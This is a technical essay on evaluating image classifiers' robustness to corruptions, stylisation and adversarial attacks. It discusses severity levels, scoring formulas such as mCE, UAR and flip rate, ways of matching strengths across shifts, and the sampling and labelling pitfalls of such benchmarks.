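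Images at the same level still vary. In the fog set, for example, each image has its own randomly generated cloud. Every image is also saved as a JPEG, which adds light compression to the intended corruption. As with AdaIN at α = 0, making the test set alters the image in a way that the strength setting doesn't control, though here the effect is probably small.

Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the five levels into one score for each corruption. They add up the model's error rates E_s at levels s = 1 to 5 and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older network:

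CE = Σ E_s(model) / Σ E_s(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich note, for instance, that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does.

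The formula also gives the five levels unequal weight. CE is a weighted average of the ratios E_s(model) / E_s(AlexNet), with weights proportional to AlexNet's errors. If AlexNet is wrong on 48% of images at level 1 and 96% at level 5, level 5 counts twice as much as level 1. Objects are also most likely to be unrecognisable at level 5. When almost nobody could classify the images, both networks' error rates approach 100%, the ratio approaches 1, and the score is less informative about the model.

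*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal features, leaves out level 5 for this reason. It reports that corruption at that level often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical. CLIP's accuracy in its tests fell most at level 5, so the largest apparent failure on ImageNet-C may occur where the old labels are least reliable.

### Why a curve says more than a point

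An evaluator can plot accuracy against strength instead of reporting one level. For an attack, robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that the model labels correctly when clean and whose distance from the decision boundary is greater than ε. The drop in robust accuracy between two budgets is the share of such correctly labelled images, out of all images, whose distance lies between them. True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

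A model that mislabels a stylised or corrupted image at level 3 may label it correctly at level 4, because the level 4 image is a new picture. The curve shows only average accuracy at each strength, so a small rise doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

Redgrave and Czajka attacked several CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at four budgets. The table compares three versions of one WideResNet. They trained the third with their method, SIP-AT, a form of adversarial training that leaves the most informative pixels of each training image unperturbed. Each figure is the average accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs.

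| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
| SIP-AT | 86.07 | 81.26 | 75.73 | 63.04 | 36.50 |

The standard network is the most accurate of the three on clean images and the least accurate at every positive budget. Testing it only at 8/255 would show that its robust accuracy is zero, but not that a change of 1/255 already causes most of the drop in accuracy.

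The other two curves also cross. SIP-AT leads by 1.2 points at 1/255, the two are practically equal at 2/255, and ordinary adversarial training leads by 9 points at 8/255. SIP-AT might therefore suit someone worried about changes too faint for an operator to see, though ordinary adversarial training is the better choice against stronger attacks. The customary test at 8/255 would miss SIP-AT's advantage on faint changes. The crossing point also depends on the task. On the bird photographs, SIP-AT in the same automatic form led up to 4/255 and was behind only at 8/255.

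Which model has the higher mean robust accuracy depends on the budgets included in the average, just as a comparison at a single budget depends on the budget chosen. Ordinary adversarial training leads SIP-AT by 67.0% to 64.1% over all four budgets, but SIP-AT leads by 78.5% to 78.0% over the two smallest.

A curve of accuracy against strength also gives some evidence about whether errors come from the model or from damaged images. If accuracy collapses while people can still see the object easily, the model is at fault. If accuracy stays high until people begin to struggle, the later errors may come largely from damaged images. A single score at high strength can't separate these cases, and two models with the same score there may have quite different curves.

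### Are the levels arbitrary?

Critics of ImageNet-C argue that its levels have no consistent meaning. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used three automatic measures of difference to compare images at each level with their originals. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions a higher level didn't always produce a clearly larger measured change. They also compared two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, one from ImageNet-C's family of corruptions and the other from research on perceived image quality. The same level number meant different amounts of blur in the two programs.

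Five fixed levels can also miss part of the range. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compares the ImageNet-C images with images made by sampling the corruption parameters continuously. On its measure of visual change, the ImageNet-C images with defocus blur all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the benchmark contains neither the mildest nor the most severe blur. According to the paper, this can bias results. Continuous sampling fills the gaps, but the distribution still has to be chosen. Uniform sampling of the program's parameters put most of the brightened images between 0.6 and 0.9 on the scale of visual change, so those strengths dominate any average.

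The mix of severities can affect which model looks better. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) tested models that divide artificial scenes into objects, first with all severities equally likely and then with mostly mild corruptions and a few severe ones. The change altered the models' scores, both individually and relative to one another. Accuracy did not fall linearly as severity increased, so replacing a few mild images with severe ones can have a disproportionately large effect.

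The main argument for fixed levels is that they make results comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only favourable corruptions. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, likewise call for standard procedures or benchmarks so that different models can be compared fairly. For attacks, Croce and colleagues report that a critic faulted an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly for its excessively large perturbations. Without an agreed budget, researchers can choose an ε at which their own defence does well or their own attack defeats every defence.

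This defence justifies comparing models at the chosen strength, but it gives no reason to think that the strength matches what a model will meet in use, or that the ranking would be the same at another strength. The convention can also influence the models. RobustBench tests models at the budget their developers trained them for, so developers have a reason to improve accuracy at 8/255 and much less reason to improve it at 2/255 or 12/255.

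As a compromise, Becker and colleagues propose keeping the established levels, so that existing results remain usable, and publishing the measured change beside each one. Readers can then see how far apart levels 2 and 3 are, for example. They caution that these measurements describe the size of the distortion and do not predict how hard the image is to recognise. A large change in brightness can leave a dog clearly visible, while a much smaller change to its face can make the breed impossible to tell.

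## How can unlike shifts be put on one scale?

A stylisation coefficient of α = 0.5 and an attack budget of ε = 4/255 have no common unit. Comparing a classifier's accuracy at these settings therefore shows whether it is more robust to style or to attack only if there is a reason to treat the two strengths as equal. A classifier that scores 60% on images stylised at α = 0.5 and 40% under attack at ε = 4/255 might score lower on images stylised at α = 0.9 than under attack at ε = 1/255.

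Pixel distance is a poor common unit for difficulty, even though evaluators can compute the ℓ2 distance between any image and its altered copy. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) compares its own blurred copies of ImageNet with those in ImageNet-C. The new copies lowered the accuracy of leading robust models more, although their mean ℓ2 distance from the originals was only 25.6, compared with 79.8 for the ImageNet-C copies.

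Evaluators can match strengths in at least four other ways. They can choose α and ε so that both shifts:

- lower a reference classifier's accuracy equally
- leave equal accuracy to models trained against them
- change the images equally on a measure of perceived difference
- leave the objects equally recognisable to people

Each rule holds a different quantity fixed, so the value of ε that matches α = 0.5 will usually depend on the rule.

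### Equal loss on a reference classifier

The rule that takes the least work compares shifts by how much they lower one existing classifier's accuracy. If stylisation at α = 0.3 and an adversarial perturbation at ε = 0.5/255 each lower it from 80% to 60%, the evaluator treats those strengths as equal.

Some attacks have no matching stylisation strength. The standard ResNet-50 in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 4/255, while Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 labelled 7.7% of fully stylised images correctly. Because α cannot exceed 1, even the strongest stylisation is milder on this scale than the usual attack. To get a match, the evaluator would have to lower ε or use a more robust reference classifier, which would change all the other matches too.

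The rule is also circular, because the reference classifier is equally robust to all the matched shifts by construction. If it relies so heavily on small-scale detail that it fails at a low α, the scale counts mild stylisation as severe. A model that uses larger shapes then looks unusually robust to style, partly because the reference classifier handles stylisation poorly. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors, which creates a similar problem because a model gets the most credit for improving on AlexNet's particular failures.

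Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, set the lower limit of each corruption's range at the point where a standard ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy. They set the upper limit at the point where the image became "visually disturbing for humans", but they describe no panel of viewers or numerical threshold for this judgement.

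Matching the ends of the ranges did not make the corruptions equally hard. Laugros and colleagues divided accuracy on the corrupted images by clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 scored 0.95 when a square hid part of the picture but only 0.72 when the colours changed.

The choice of ranges also affects their main conclusion, that robustness to attacks and robustness to common corruptions are independent. The standard network and one trained against PGD attacks both averaged 0.85 over the ten corruptions. But the PGD-trained network did better on noise (0.95 against 0.81) and blur (0.94 against 0.78), and worse on reduced contrast (0.75 against 0.87) and shifted images (0.81 against 0.89). These gains and losses happened to cancel out at the strengths tested, and with a narrower range of contrast changes, adversarial training might have appeared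 to help.

### Equal accuracy after training

A classifier may fail on stylised images only because it has never trained on any. To allow for this, an evaluator can train a separate model against each shift, then treat strengths of different shifts as equivalent when their specialised models are equally accurate.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use this idea to compare attacks on CIFAR-10. They define the strength of an attack P as the lowest error that any model in a chosen class could achieve against it:

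s(P) = min_h err(h, P)

Nobody can compute this minimum, so they estimate it with ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on P, averaging over three training runs.

They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks include the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ kinds, ReColor's colour changes, two that bend the image (StAdv and elastic), two that alter its JPEG encoding, and one with a limit on perceptual distance. The 20 strengths are even steps in each attack's own ε. For ℓ2 attacks, for example, ε rises to 2.5 in steps of 0.125. The tenth strength of one attack therefore need not be as hard as the tenth strength of another. Dai and colleagues allow for this afterwards by dividing each model's accuracy by that of the specialised network:

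competitiveness ratio = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here acc(h, P) is the tested model's accuracy under attack P, and acc*(P) is the specialised network's. If the tested model has 30% accuracy and the specialised network has 60%, the ratio is 50. The average-case score is the mean ratio over the 180 attacks and the unattacked images, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

The highest average-case score was 67.76, for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since acc*(P) cannot exceed 100%, even the model with that score was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one attack, whereas random guessing among ten classes would be about 10% accurate. Attacks that bend the image were generally the hardest, and no model averaged more than 38.48 on elastic attacks.

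The formula for combining the accuracies can change how the models rank. When Dai and colleagues divided each model's lowest accuracy by the specialised networks' lowest accuracy, instead of taking the lowest ratio, the top three models in the worst-case ranking stayed the same but their order reversed.

Dai and colleagues also calculate a stability constant, which measures how much a model's accuracy varies between attacks of nearly equal strength. They take each pair of attacks that includes one the model trained on (or no attack) and differs in strength by at most three percentage points, divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in strength, and report the largest result. One model's constant is 5,823. A 58.23-point difference in accuracy would give this value if the strengths differed by 0.01 points, which is one image in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000. Chance variation in training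 the ResNet-18s can easily produce a difference in strength this small, so the constant is a fragile measure.

Matching on specialised models is less circular than matching on a standard classifier, because the specialised models have had practice with the shift. It still depends on the ResNet-18 architecture and on how well adversarial training works. If training against an attack fails for technical reasons, the attack counts as strong even if people can easily recognise the images. Dai and colleagues also kept the version of each network that did best on the test set, which slightly inflates acc*.

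Dividing by acc* partly corrects for damaged images, since they can make the specialised model fail too. But as in a retraining control, the specialised model may learn from traces that people cannot see, and then the division does not correct for the damage.

### Two versions of ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark of attacks that a model's developers did not prepare for. Its rules for setting strengths and combining scores have changed since OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced its original measure, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). Dai and colleagues give the formula for one type of attack as

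UAR = 100 × Σ acc(h, ε) / Σ acc*(ε)

with both sums running over the chosen sizes. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over attack types. The 2019 version also used adversarially trained models to choose the sizes. In its CIFAR-10 test, for example, the developers kept doubling an attack's size until such a model's accuracy fell below 40%.

The later edition of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also presents ImageNet-UA with eighteen new attacks. Each attack uses projected gradient descent to adjust variables δ, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Because ε limits these variables rather than the pixels directly, its units differ from attack to attack. The medium setting of ε is 15 under ℓ2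 for snow, 5 under ℓ2 for pixelation and 0.05 under ℓ∞ for a wood-grain pattern.

Kaufmann and colleagues list low, medium and high sizes for every attack but give no rule for making one attack's medium size equivalent to another's. Their main score, UA2, is the mean of a model's accuracies on only eight of the nineteen attacks, each at its medium size. Unlike mUAR, UA2 does not divide by a specialised model's accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable.

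A plain mean makes the ranking sensitive to the size of each attack. The table compares percentages for DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of images without labels, and an adversarially trained ViT.

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large | Adversarially trained ViT-base |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 |
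| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Mean (UA2) | 27.7 | 25.8 |

DINOv2 leads the ViT by about two points. If the Kaleidoscope attack, which overlays coloured polygons, were strong enough to reduce both models to zero, the ViT would lead with a mean of 24.8%, against 22.0% for DINOv2.

Scores depend on the thoroughness of the search as well as its size limit. With random, unoptimised versions of the eight attacks, a standard ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and one trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 43.2%. With optimised versions, the order reversed, and they scored 1.6% and 13.9%. An incomplete search may also have inflated DINOv2's scores. Its accuracy was 15.3% under ordinary PGD with ε = 4/255, but two of the attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0%. UA2 also relies on PGD, so stronger searches might lower its scores for DINOv2.

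### Equal perceptual distance

Instead of measuring accuracy, an evaluator can measure how different each altered image looks. The best-known learned measure is LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of a trained network such as AlexNet. In a simple form, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) contains the network's normalised features from several layers. The full version also weights the features, using people's judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to an original. Dai and colleagues describe LPIPS as closer to human perception than the ℓp norms. To match α with ε, the evaluator would find the settings at which stylised and attacked images have the same average distance from their originals.

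This rule fixes the amount of visible change, but not how recognisable the object remains. As with pixel distance, a large change can leave the object obvious while a smaller one removes it.

LPIPS is also circular in its own way, because its features come from an image classifier that may share the tested model's reliance on small-scale detail. An attack can exploit errors in the measure by finding changes that people notice but that barely alter AlexNet's features. The two leaders in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking were trained within the same LPIPS limit, so their results on its LPIPS attacks are weak evidence of how they handle an unfamiliar kind of change. Using several distances based on different networks would reduce the dependence on AlexNet, but classifiers with similar training may share the same errors.

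### Equal recognition by people

If an evaluator chooses α and ε so that people name the object equally often under each shift, the scale doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses. Of the four rules, only this one directly tests whether the original label still fits. People could still differ in how well they know the classes, and the matched strengths would depend on how long they saw each image and which answers they could choose from.

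Weak shifts are hard to match this way, because people may recognise almost every object over a wide range of strengths. Matching works better at strengths where recognition has begun to fall, for example to 90%. Kaufmann and colleagues' medium sizes were roughly matched by this standard. People chose the right label for 90.0% to 93.4% of images under seven of the attacks, but for only 80.2% under Glitch.

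For adversarial attacks, people would have to judge a new set of images for each tested model. A value of ε that matches α on one model's images may not match it on another's, particularly if an attack has to alter the object more visibly to mislead a robust model.

### A change of ranking

In an invented example, an evaluator attacks two models at ε = 2/255 and wants to add a stylised test of equal strength. A reference classifier is as accurate on the attacked images as on images stylised at α = 0.3, but people recognise the attacked images as often as images stylised at α = 0.7. The evaluator averages each model's accuracy on the attacked and stylised images.

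| Model | Attack, ε = 2/255 | Style, α = 0.3 | Style, α = 0.7 | Average, matched on classifier | Average, matched on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 66% | 30% | 65% | 47% |
| B | 52% | 70% | 54% | 61% | 53% |

Model A leads when the evaluator matches on the reference classifier, but model B leads when the evaluator matches on people. Model A also looks slightly more robust to style than to attack at α = 0.3, but much less robust to style than to attack at α = 0.7.

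If one model had been more accurate at every α and every ε, no matching rule could have changed the order of these averages. An evaluator can check this by plotting both models' accuracy across the full range of each shift before choosing a rule. If neither model leads throughout, the ranking depends on the rule, and the evaluator should report the averages under more than one rule.

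## What does accuracy against the original labels show, and what does it miss?

After fixing the strength of a shift, an evaluator runs the model on the clean and perturbed versions of every photograph and scores both answers against the same label. Many papers report only the two accuracies, but the paired answers also show which images the model got wrong each time.

### A table of paired answers

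Suppose a model correctly labels 800 of 1,000 clean images and 420 of the perturbed copies of those 1,000 images. For 20 of those 420 copies, it had mislabelled the clean version.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image right | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Clean image wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

An evaluator can calculate several figures from this table, and they answer different questions.

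| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | 420/1,000 = 42% | How often is the model right on images like these? |
| Drop | 80% − 42% = 38 points | How many more errors does it make per 100 images? |
| Flip rate | 400/800 = 50% | On what share of the images it had right does it now fail? |
| Ratio of accuracies | 42%/80% = 52.5% | How much of its clean accuracy does it keep? |

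The drop and the ratio are net figures, because the 20 newly correct answers offset 20 of the 400 flips. A perturbation that caused 100 flips and corrected 100 earlier errors would produce no drop in accuracy but a flip rate of 12.5%. Brightening could do this if it made dark photographs easier to classify and washed out pale ones.

Adversarial tests usually work as AutoAttack does and count every image that the model mislabelled when clean as an error, so there are no newly correct answers. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this part of the definition of robust accuracy. By that rule the model above scores 40%, and robust accuracy becomes a simple product:

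robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − flip rate)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that robust accuracy depends on both how well a model classifies clean images and how well it withstands the attack. For example, of the two leading RobustBench models, the attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 19.97 points and the ImageNet model's by 18.94. But the ImageNet model classified a smaller share of clean images correctly, so its flip rate, the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong, was higher (24.1% against 21.3%).

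*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that evaluators who run several attacks also combine their results image by image. Suppose two attacks each flip 300 of the 800 images, with 200 in common. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone. Together they flip 400 images, so the model withstands both attacks on only 40% of the test set.

### Which images count towards attack success

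The attack success rate is normally the same as the flip rate, and its denominator includes only images that the model originally classified correctly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacks only such images, to avoid trivial successes. Without this rule, an attack that did nothing would count as successful on the 200 images that the model had already mislabelled. Counting every wrong answer on the copies above would give a success rate of 58%, although the perturbation flipped only half of the images that the model originally classified correctly.

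Accuracy and attack success then have different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by all images for accuracy and by the correctly classified ones for attack success, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. *RDI* (2025) nevertheless sets adversarial accuracy equal to one minus the success rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that this holds for a model with 100% clean accuracy. In the example, the formula would give an adversarial accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is 42%.

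Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that some count any change from the model's original answer, even a change from one wrong label to another.

Restricting the count to correctly classified images means that each model is tested on a different set. Suppose a weaker model labels only 500 of the clean images correctly, all of them among the 800 that the first model labelled correctly. If 150 of the 500 flip, its flip rate is 30%, compared with 50% for the first model. But the 500 images are probably the easy ones. If the first model flips on 125 of them and on 275 of the other 300, its flip rate on the shared images is 25%, and it is the more robust of the two. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing models only on images that all of them classify correctly when clean. Geirhos and colleagues applied the same filter to the source photographs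 for their cue-conflict test.

### Drop, ratio and corruption error

ImageNet-C's corruption error (CE) divides a model's error rates E_s, summed over the five severities, by AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images:

relative CE = Σ [E_s(model) − E_clean(model)] / Σ [E_s(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The results for JPEG compression show how much these measures can differ. VGG-19 is a later and more accurate network than AlexNet. Its accuracy on the compressed images is about 43%, calculated from its rounded CE of 94 and AlexNet's error rate of 60.7%.

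| Measure | AlexNet | VGG-19 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 72.4% | VGG-19 |
| Accuracy on compressed images | 39.3% | 42.9% | VGG-19 |
| CE | 100 | 94 | VGG-19 |
| Drop | 17.2 points | 29.5 points | AlexNet |
| Ratio of accuracies | 69.6% | 59.3% | AlexNet |
| Relative CE | 100 | 172 | AlexNet |

VGG-19 labels more images correctly in both conditions, so it is the better choice of the two. But it scores worse on every measure that compares a network with its own clean accuracy, because it had more correct answers to lose.

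Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced relative CE to test whether newer networks cope better with corruption or are simply more accurate on everything. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had a CE of 76.7 but a relative CE of 105.0, and they concluded that most of the progress since AlexNet came from higher accuracy in general. A less accurate network can also score better on both measures for good reason. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its average CE (73.4) and relative CE (92.8) are both lower.

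Relative CE is very sensitive to small accuracy losses on corruptions that hardly affect AlexNet. Changes in brightness lower AlexNet's accuracy by 13.0 points, while Gaussian noise lowers it by 45.1. Each additional point of accuracy that another network loses therefore raises its relative CE by 7.7 for brightness but by only 2.2 for noise.

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide by a baseline at all. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) favours doing so, for the same reason as Hendrycks and Dietterich. Croce and colleagues simply average accuracy on corrupted images over all corruption types and severities. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) lists another option, effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under shift with the accuracy expected from its performance on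 clean images.

The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy can make a poor network appear robust. An untrained network that guesses at random is as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its ratio is 1, the score of a completely robust network. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the ratio but acknowledges this weakness, so it compares ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy. Guessing also raises the ratio more for weak trained networks than for strong ones. With ten equally common classes, a network reduced to guessing on corrupted images still scores about 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.5 if its clean accuracy was 20% but only 0.11 if it was 90%.

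*Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors on noisy images, uses the same ratio and claims that it allows comparisons between models and between datasets because it is independent of absolute performance. The paper's results seem to conflict with that independence, because they show a linear relationship between the detectors' accuracy and their ratios.

Clean accuracy should appear beside any of these relative figures, and it needs a reference point too. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures the clean accuracy lost to robustness by subtracting an ordinary network's clean accuracy from a robust network's. On all four of its tracks, the loss looked smaller when the ordinary network had the same architecture as the robust one than when it was the best ordinary network available. Comparing against a weak ordinary network can make the loss look smaller still.

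The loss of clean accuracy that is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues argue that any loss may be unacceptable if attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm. Redgrave and Czajka's adversarially trained WideResNet was 9.7 points less accurate than their standard one on clean images but 45.5 points more accurate under attack at 8/255. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 18% of the images, because only then does it make fewer errors overall.

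### What a correct clean answer cannot prove

If the model labelled the clean photograph x correctly, it could recognise the object there, so the perturbation must have contributed to its different answer on the copy, T(x). This is a useful control, but it doesn't show that the new answer is a mistake, because the object may no longer be visible in T(x).

In the notation used earlier, a correct answer on a clean image establishes that f(x) = c(x). But the evaluator needs to establish that c(T(x)) = c(x), which does not involve the model f, so even 100% clean accuracy would not help.

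Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with an unlimited budget can succeed by turning the image into a real example of another class. If the attack did this to every image, even a flawless model would have a flip rate of 100%.

Someone therefore has to look at the copies. Suppose people audit all 800 copies whose originals the model labelled correctly. They find that 60 of the 400 flipped images are damaged, and that none of the 400 still classified correctly is. That leaves 340 genuine misclassifications among 740 intact images:

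genuine misclassification rate = 340/740 = 45.9%

The damaged images have to be removed from both the failure count and the total. Dividing 340 by the original 800 would give 42.5%, which counts the 60 damaged images as tests that the model passed.

Auditing only the flips, which are the apparent failures, can lower the failure rate but never raise it, and the correction may be wrong. If 60 of the correctly classified copies were damaged too, the genuine failure rate would be 340/680, or 50%, the same as before the audit, but an evaluator who checked only the flips would report 45.9%.

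### Doubtful labels and several objects

An undamaged image can also have more than one reasonable label. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) took the ImageNet photographs for which a ResNet-101's answer did not match the original label, and asked five online workers per photograph whether the network's answer was relevant to the image. When they counted an answer as correct if at least four workers had approved it, the network's top-1 error fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. In most of the examples they show, the predicted class is present in the picture. For instance, a photograph labelled "airliner" also shows a wing.

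They then attacked the correctly labelled photographs from 20 classes, which reduced the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. The workers agreed with 22.01% of its answers on the attacked images. This percentage appears to cover only the answers that the attack flipped from right to wrong. The attack flipped 69.35% of the images, and counting the answers the workers agreed with as correct reduced the error rate by 15.26 points, which is 22% of 69.35.

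One of these photographs shows a jeep with a red cross on it, and the attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance". The jeep is still visible after the attack, but "ambulance" is hardly a mistake. An evaluator can set such cases aside by listing every acceptable label for each clean photograph before the test.

The 22% figure is probably generous, because the workers saw a suggested class and only had to say yes or no. When Stock and Cisse showed them only the parts of the image that had most influenced the network, they agreed with 30.80% of its answers. The review of clean images was also one-sided, because it covered only the network's errors and so could not raise its error rate.

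A wrong label distorts the paired table in another way. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky". If the model answers "wolf" to the clean image, the evaluator records an error and leaves the image out of the flip rate. If the model answers "husky" to the clean image and "wolf" to the copy, the evaluator records a flip even though "wolf" is correct.

### Artefacts of the pipeline

The program that makes the copies can lower a model's score even when it applies none of the intended shift, as Theodoridis and colleagues found with AdaIN at α = 0. The evaluator can measure this loss by running the whole pipeline at zero strength, then subtract it from the total drop.

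If the model in the example labels 770 of the 1,000 zero-strength copies correctly, the pipeline accounts for three points of the 38-point drop in accuracy and the shift accounts for the other 35. The evaluator should also use the zero-strength copies as the baseline for counting flips. Otherwise, some images that failed because of the pipeline will be counted as failures under the shift.

Clean and perturbed images also need the same resizing, cropping and file format. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small differences between scores in separate papers may come from preprocessing.

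### Sampling error in paired data

A different sample of 1,000 photographs would have given a slightly different drop. If b is the number of flips, c the number of newly correct answers and N the number of images, the usual estimate of the uncertainty is

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With b = 400, c = 20 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.66 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about 38 ± 3.3 points. Treating the clean and perturbed scores as coming from separate sets of photographs would give ± 3.9 points.

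Pairing matters more when the drop is small. Suppose a mild shift causes 40 flips and 10 new correct answers, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The paired interval is 3 ± 1.4 points, which excludes zero. The unpaired interval is 3 ± 3.6 points, so an evaluator who used it could not rule out that the shift had no effect. Readers cannot calculate the paired interval if a paper reports only the two accuracies, because they also need b and c.

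Several copies of one photograph are not independent observations. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million images made from 50,000 photographs. Treating every copy as a new observation makes confidence intervals far too narrow, so an evaluator should resample whole photographs, keeping all the copies of each one together. Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in the choice of photographs, not for damaged images or an attack that was too weak.

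### Measuring stability without labels

An evaluator can ignore the labels and measure how much the model's output changes when the image does. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by tilting the picture a little further each time. For most types of image change, its main score is based on how often the model's top answer changes from one frame to the next. This rate, which they call the flip probability, includes changes from one wrong label to another. When the pictures were gradually rescaled, a ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs of adjacent frames.

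Users sometimes need to know whether a model's prediction is stable. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives the example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. It may be hard to say whether the decision was correct, but if the applicant challenges it, the insurer would benefit from showing that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

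Embeddings allow a finer measurement. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes to represent an image, before any classifier turns it into a label. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied six foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that other developers adapt to particular tasks. Four belong to OpenAI's CLIP family and two to Meta's DINOv2. Liu and colleagues altered images in nine ways, including JPEG compression, fog and several kinds of blur, at five evenly spaced strengths each. They define three measures of how far the embeddings spread, though two of them are equivalent because one is the square root of the other. Their preferred measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image:

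R = min_c max_k ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖₂

Here P(x, k) is image x altered at strength k, f maps an image to its embedding, and c is the centre of the ball. Every embedding has length 1, so R ranges from 0, when the embedding doesn't move, to 1.

Liu and colleagues then used labels to check whether the radius is related to accuracy. The table gives some of their results for two classifiers, one built on CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other on DINOv2 ViT-g/14. Food101 is a collection of photographs of 101 dishes.

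| Test images | CLIP classifier | DINOv2 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet, glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |
| Food101, clean | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Food101, frost | 79.3% | 85.0% |

Across the nine alterations, the average loss of accuracy correlated strongly with the average radius (0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier). A developer with no labelled images could therefore use the radius to predict which alterations will reduce a given classifier's accuracy most. However, each correlation rests on only nine points and compares alterations within one classifier, so it doesn't show that a model with a smaller radius is more accurate than one with a larger radius.

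Liu and colleagues' own training experiment is a reason for doubt. They trained the CLIP model further so that JPEG compression would move its embeddings less. When they rewarded only stability, the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy on clean images fell to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When they gave equal weight to preserving the original embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%. A network that ignores its input gets a perfect score for stability, as it does for the ratio of accuracies.

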